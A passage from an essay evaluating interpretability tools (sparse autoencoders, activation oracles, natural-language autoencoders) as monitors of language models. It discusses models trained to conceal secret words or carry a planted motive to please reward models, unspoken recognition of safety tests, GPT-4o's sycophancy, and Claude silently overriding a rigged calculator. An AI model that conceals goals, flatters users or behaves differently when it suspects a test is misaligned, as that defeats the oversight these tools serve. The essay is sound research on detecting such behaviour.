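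Autoencoder probes won on some of the 113 sets, but with so many comparisons, some wins would happen by luck. To see what a practical researcher would gain from them, Kantamneni and colleagues took each set of texts, chose whichever method did best on a separate validation sample, and measured how well it did on new texts. Adding autoencoder probes to the options did not consistently improve the result. The autoencoders' features helped them notice some problems in the data, such as mislabeled sentences, but they found that ordinary probes could reveal similar problems.

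AxBench, by Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, tested both detection and steering, which means changing a model's activations to change what it writes. It used 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the labels of existing autoencoder features, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage. Another language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the user's instructions and staying fluent. These are the average results:

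| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.91 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.92 | 0.16 |

Plain instructions were by far the best way to steer the network, and the simplest calculation on activations beat the autoencoders at both steering and detection. Counting words scored 0.91 at detection without looking inside the network, so a high detection score is little evidence that a tool helps us understand the network.

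The third group, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, chose a task closer to practical safety work: detecting harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary probe was nearly perfect on both the familiar and the disguised requests. No single autoencoder feature was enough. About 20 features together fitted the familiar requests well but did distinctly worse on the disguised ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations than on the originals, so the autoencoder must have lost some of the relevant information. The team decided to give this line of research a lower priority.

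Defenders made two good replies. One came from Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025), who argued that people had been steering with the wrong features. Some features respond to a topic in the text the model reads, others affect what the model writes, and few do both. When the researchers dropped features that had little effect on the output, steering scores rose by a factor of two to three, which made autoencoders competitive with some methods that need labeled examples. Even tripled, though, a score of 0.17 would still be well below the score for plain instructions.

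Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) replied that the comparisons had all used concepts the researchers already had in mind. Anyone who can collect examples of harmful requests can train a probe for them. An autoencoder doesn't need such examples, so its proper use is to suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for. This is a fair point about the tool's purpose, but success is harder to measure there, because researchers can't simply count right and wrong answers as they can for a known concept. Somebody still has to find out whether each suggestion is correct.

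Auditing a model is a natural way to test whether a tool can make discoveries, but the results are mixed. Autoencoders helped to uncover an objective that Anthropic had planted in a model. In AuditBench, however, tools that generated varied prompts did better than tools that examined a model's internals.

Korznikov and colleagues trained near-random autoencoders that scored 0.69 on a classification task that allowed only a few features, while normal autoencoders scored 0.72. Most of the success at that task can therefore be explained without appealing to what the normal autoencoders learned in training.

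Potts, who worked on AxBench, nevertheless strongly supports interpretability research and thinks it unfair to say that the field has produced no improvements. In 2013, for example, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for seeing which parts of an image influenced a network, and what they learned helped them design a better image classifier. This is the right kind of feedback because a classifier's score on new images doesn't depend on how convincing the explanation behind its design sounds.

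### Why usefulness and truth come apart

A tool can help even when its descriptions are wrong, because most tasks depend on only part of what a description implies. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" actually responds to role-play. If most of the deception in a company's test conversations happens during role-play, the feature will be a useful alarm, and every success will seem to confirm the label. But it will miss lies in ordinary conversations, which the company cares about most. Trusting the label because the alarm has worked repeats the navigator's mistake, since the alarm's success depends on the conversations staying similar.

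The table from AxBench contains a milder example. When researchers chose features by their labels, detection was poor, at 0.70. When they ignored the labels and chose by performance, it rose to 0.92. The autoencoders contained good detectors for most of the concepts, but researchers often could not find them by their labels. The higher figure mainly shows that a large collection of directions usually includes an adequate detector, and by itself it doesn't show that the autoencoder described the network well.

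An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without finding the features that produced them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from known features. Their autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in those activations but recovered only 9% of the true features. An investigator studying a real network could measure how much variation an autoencoder accounts for, but couldn't calculate the share of true features it recovers, because those features aren't known.

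Successful interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which researchers changed activations along a chosen direction and got the output they expected, but only because the change switched on a different pathway from the one the network normally uses. Similarly, someone can move a car by pushing it downhill and learn very little about its engine. The intervention meets Kitcher's first condition, but it fails as evidence of how the network normally works because it can succeed even when the researchers are seriously wrong about that.

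True descriptions can also be of no practical use. As Arad and colleagues' features show, a label can correctly say what a feature responds to even when the feature has almost no influence on what the model writes. A description may also be too narrow to matter. The feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations had an accurate description, but one with no obvious use. The network may also have a backup for a correctly identified part, so that removing the part changes nothing. And sometimes a simpler method already works, as plain instructions do for steering.

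For this reason, doing worse than a baseline is much better evidence about whether to buy a tool than about whether its descriptions are true. A taxi driver who knows the way may arrive sooner than someone following a map, even if the map is accurate.

Success at a task is strong evidence for a description only if a wrong description would probably have led to failure. Suppose steering with a correctly labeled feature makes a model write about the labeled topic 80% of the time, and steering with a feature whose label is wrong but related does so 40% of the time. Successful steering then has a likelihood ratio of only 2, and raises a 50% confidence in the label to 67%. Now suppose the label also implies something nobody would otherwise expect, such as that a "deception" feature will stay inactive during fiction and become active during a dull conversation about invoices. If this happens 60%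 of the time when the label is correct and 3% of the time when it is wrong, observing it has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the same 50% to about 95%, even though the test may have no practical use.

A success can be both practical and informative, and Potts describes a missed opportunity for one of this kind. In 2025 OpenAI's model GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed this from its behaviour, traced the causes without closely analysing its internals, and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no warning came from its circuits or activations. If an interpretability tool had indicated the change before anyone saw it in the model's answers, the users' complaints a few days later would have independently confirmed that the tool was right.

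## The tests applied to one tool: programs that describe a neural network's internal states in words

In a newer family of interpretability tools, a language model describes another model's activations in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to work out what each feature means, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic has used such descriptions to examine its Claude models before release, partly to find out whether a model recognised a safety test without mentioning it. Nobody can directly check what a model recognised, so these tools need the same kinds of indirect tests as Galileo's telescope did. Researchers have tried most of these tests, though rarely all on the same version of a tool.

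### From activations to sentences

The two main types are activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations without a specific question. In both, the model that describes the activations, called the verbalizer, usually starts as a copy of the model under study, called the target.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples whose answers they knew from the text. Some examples asked about a hidden instruction to the target, such as to act like a pirate, and others asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. Many asked for the words just before or after the place that the activations came from. To use an oracle, a researcher writes a question with a few placeholder symbols in front of it. Software adds the target's activations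 to the oracle's own at those positions, and the oracle writes an answer.

An NLA can learn without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a cycle that goes like this:

1. The target reads a text, and software records its activation at one word and one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages.
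3. Another copy of the target, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation).

The NLAs for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score rose. The developers therefore first train the verbalizer to imitate Claude's summaries of the texts, then penalise it for drifting far from that style.

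In one example, the prompt was the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 tends to finish it with a line about a starving rabbit. The researchers took the activation at the line break, before the model had written the second line. The resulting description predicted a humorous verse about a rabbit and gave possible endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". It also quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

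The rabbit could be a plan that the verbalizer found in the activation, or it could be a guess, since many people would think of a rabbit after reading about a carrot and "grab it". To find out whether the activation mattered, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the target's activation at the line break. The target's rhyme changed as intended about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

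### What the verbalizer can supply by itself

The schoolboys in Greenwich drew canals where there were only dots. A verbalizer can fill gaps with far more prior knowledge than they had, because it is a language model trained on a large part of the internet. For example, once it has recovered "Eiffel Tower" from the activations, it can supply "Paris" from its own knowledge. It can also recover the target's text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. If the text mentions modular arithmetic just before the target corrects itself, the description "the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic" may be only a paraphrase of the text.

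A good reconstruction score does not rule out either possibility. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the score shows only that a description identifies an activation, which a false description can also do. Similarly, a library's shelf mark leads to the right book without describing its contents.

An example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but a reconstructor could still infer from them that the sentence reveals someone's real name and that the surname sounds something like "-zell". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites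 a similar result for a related tool. That tool's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

### Taking the activations away

One control is to ask the same questions without supplying any activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to two older methods. LIT, a forerunner of activation oracles, trains the verbalizer to answer questions. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no special training. On questions about facts such as a country's currency, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38% with Llama 3.1 8B. An ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text also averaged 64%.

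Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy also averaged 64%. High scores on these questions therefore can't show that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the text.

A fairer test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer has not. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. The verbalizer then had to answer from activations that the target produced on reading little more than a name. These are the scores for country:

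| Invented people | Text alone | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| The same attributes, shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT's 72% depended on names that hint at a country. When the target had learned the shuffled facts, the verbalizer's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones.

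They also ran the reverse test, with a verbalizer that had learned about the invented people and a target that had not. The target's activations could not contain the answers, yet LIT was right 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had ten or fewer possible values. But only the verbalizer had learned those values, so even correct guesses relied on its own knowledge.

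The zeros in the table are harder to interpret, because a target may be able to name a person's favourite board game without representing it in its activations every time it reads the person's name. Karvonen and colleagues made this point in reply, after building their own version of the shuffled test. Their targets answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge was fragile. Their oracles still got about 14% right on openly available models, against about 5% for untrained copies, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Most of the answers were wrong, but shuffled facts can't be guessed from a name, so some information probably did come from the activations.

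Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) used a stricter control in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, keeping the words the same and changing only the target's state. Some targets received a complete problem, such as a swimming pool 25 metres by 10, and others received one that lacked a necessary measurement. The researchers found 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in responses to both, and gave the oracle only the activations from those fragments. In 53 of the 54 pairs, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, so the likelihood ratio of such a report was within a few percent of 1.

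*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, 2026) argues that such tests can make oracles look worse than they are. On a test for sycophancy, an oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "No". But its preference for "No" tended to be weaker when the true answer was yes, and its AUROC was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The swimming-pool test compared only final verdicts, so it could have missed a similar shift.

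Jakkli and colleagues also found a case where an oracle did better than a reader of the text. They pushed a target model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected this push, although it was too small for another language model to notice any change in what the target wrote.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. With nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate when given an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model could not report when asked. But the verbalizer, which had extra training, may have inferred some of that information itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text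 alone, so the text supports better inferences than Qwen made.

### Claims that someone can check, and claims that nobody can

The familiar cases for this tool are claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Lek and colleagues split the descriptions from four NLAs released by Anthropic into separate claims, and found that the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of them. Some of these claims may still be right about the network's internal state, since a plan to write "rabbit", for example, would not appear in the text. The same descriptions let another model answer 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly, and pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

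The themes in an NLA's descriptions are more reliable than the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA might correctly place a text in Korean dynastic history, then name a chronicle that the text never mentions. The rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

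Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded claims the text confirmed. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward also corrects only errors that can be found by checking the text, so a verbalizer could learn to quote accurately and still be just as wrong about what the target intends.

The tool can be moved to another model if that model differs little from the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss of reconstruction when an NLA reads a lightly retrained copy of its original target. Retraining the verbalizer can be riskier. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), oracles trained further on a concept developed a blind spot for it. The researchers' online summary of the same name adds that an ordinary oracle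 could still recover the concept, and that the failing oracle was usually confident.

### Asking again and asking elsewhere

The easiest way to repeat the measurement is to ask the same oracle the same question several times. Bauer and colleagues did this with models trained to give hints about a secret word without using it. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, they were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that a user who can list the possible words in advance does better by having the oracle score each one.

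Repeating a test can't expose a bias that affects every answer. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369.

A verbalizer from another family of models would be a more independent check, but so far such verbalizers have been inaccurate. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0% and 20% on the questions about facts, where Llama had scored 41% to 84%. An easier check is to retrain the same kind of verbalizer. Lek and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but differed in how plausible their descriptions were.

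Other instruments have confirmed some individual findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested Claude had worked out the answer beforehand, and tracing the influence between features gave the same result. That method also reads activations, so it could share some errors with the NLA.

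The best confirmation came from training data, which the verbalizer could not have affected. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found foreign prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. Successes like this one are selected, however, and a user would also need to know how many similar leads were not confirmed.

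### Blanks for a describing tool

For an activation oracle, the simplest blank is a question with no activations attached. Jakkli and colleagues tried this on topics that the Chinese model Qwen3 tends to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. It started as a copy of Qwen3, so it had learned the same facts, and its training had apparently weakened the censorship. When the oracle reports information that Qwen3 withholds, that information may therefore come from the oracle's own knowledge rather than from Qwen3's activations.

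Ordinary use is the nearest thing to a blank for claims that a model recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 descriptions from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any of them mentioned being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), and both were conversations about designing tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems, they flagged 26% of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), although Claude had not mentioned a test in its answers.

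Counting a transcript when even one description in 50 contains a mention magnifies small differences. If descriptions are independent, 4% of transcripts corresponds to a mention in about one description in 1,200, and 26% to one in about 170. Slightly more frequent stray mentions could explain the gap. SWE-bench problems also have a recognisable format, and one description named it. The verbalizer, a copy of Claude, could have recognised the format from recovered text.

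The developers also rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and the share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in all eleven sets. Pushing the target's activations towards or away from "this is a test" changed the share in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but point out that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would pass the same checks as a belief about being tested.

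*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing other tools by repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights, but none of these studies reports doing so. Researchers could randomise the target's weights and train a new NLA on its activations, starting the verbalizer and reconstructor from the ordinary trained model so that they can still write and read English. If the descriptions mentioned plans and suspicions nearly as often as they do for the trained target, those mentions would be poor evidence of anything the target had learned. Giving random activations to an existing verbalizer would be less informative, since it might produce nonsense only because it was not trained on such inputs.

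### Secret words and a hidden motive

Some of the best evidence for these tools comes from tests on models that were given a secret to conceal. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 models that each concealed a different word. It named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although it had never before been given activations from a retrained model. NLAs can also reveal concealed words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers to twelve models that concealed "moon", "ship" or "snow", and the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. "Moon" and "snow" are common words, so these rates are most informative when compared with how often the same verbalizer produces the words for a model with no secret.

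Anthropic also tried its NLA on the model with a planted motive to please reward models. Without access to the training data, an automated investigator found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the NLA and in less than 3% without it. The developers had built the verbalizer from the model with the motive, so it had been trained on the same fabricated documents, and its descriptions sometimes named the invented Oxford study in them. The verbalizer may have got this from the activations or reproduced it from its training. An investigator may not care which, but the difference matters for deciding what the instrument measures. Researchers could check by giving this verbalizer activations from an ordinary copy of Claude and counting how often it still named the study.

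Researchers can also deliberately give a model the ability to recognise when it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether such a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. The researchers ask the question with the two options in each order, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

### Predicting what a model will do

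If a description explains why a model did something, it should help people predict what would change the result. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Another language model had to predict which edits would matter, using the transcript alone or with the help of an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder.

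None of the three tools improved the predictions. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it is more convincing because several of the authors had helped develop the tools. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, they included an explicit statement that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

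This is compatible with the success in the Russian case, where the descriptions gave researchers an idea they could check in the training data. In the prediction task, the descriptions had to be enough to distinguish real causes from merely plausible ones without any further experiment.

| Test | What researchers have done | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases and transfer | Checked claims against the text; moved NLAs to retrained targets | Themes are fairly reliable and details often false; small changes to the target do little harm | A check on claims about beliefs and plans |
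| Other observers and instruments | Repeated questions; compared findings with other tools and with training data | Agreement removes many errors; some findings confirmed | An accurate verbalizer from another model family; a count of failed leads |
| Null inputs | Withheld activations; kept the words and changed the target's state | Oracles often gave much the same answers | The whole procedure on a random network |
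| Planted facts or objectives | Hid words, invented biographies and a motive | Better than earlier tools, but most attempts fail | A verbalizer that has not learned the planted motive; detection rates for natural cases |
| Practical use | Investigated models; predicted the effects of edits | Helped find a planted motive and faulty data; no help with predictions | Success on natural behaviour, compared with reading the transcript |

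### What one description supports

Suppose an NLA describes an activation with the words "this is a safety evaluation context", and the target has written nothing about a test. The user can conclude that something in the activation led this verbalizer to write about testing. If similar words recur at neighbouring positions, the theme is more likely to be real and is worth checking against other evidence. The user can't yet conclude that the target believed it was being tested, or that such a belief affected its behaviour. A description that doesn't mention testing would be only weak evidence that the target didn't suspect a test.

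The figures of 26% and 4% mean that a SWE-bench transcript is 6.5 times as likely to be flagged as one from an ordinary coding session. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag indicates a transcript's source, which the researchers already knew. To get a likelihood ratio for the target's belief, they would need cases in which they knew what the target believed.

The most useful further experiment would create such cases while keeping the text the same. Researchers would train a verbalizer on an ordinary model and then leave it unchanged. Another group would train one copy of the model to treat even-numbered dates in a prompt as a sign of a test, and a second copy to treat odd-numbered dates that way. Each copy would also learn to respond to a detected test in some recognisable but harmless way, to confirm what it had detected. Both copies would read the same prompts, half of which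 would look like tests and half like ordinary requests. Before using the verbalizer, the researchers would train a probe to check that the difference was present in the activations.

A verbalizer that relied on the text would give similar descriptions for both copies. The verbalizer couldn't rely on knowing the rules either, because it would never have learned them. Suppose the verbalizer mentioned testing in 60% of the cases where a copy's rule indicated a test and 5% of the cases where the rule didn't, however artificial the prompt looked. A mention would then have a likelihood ratio of 12 for the planted state. If mentions depended on how artificial the prompt looked and not on the rule, the existing reports of unspoken suspicion would be much less convincing.
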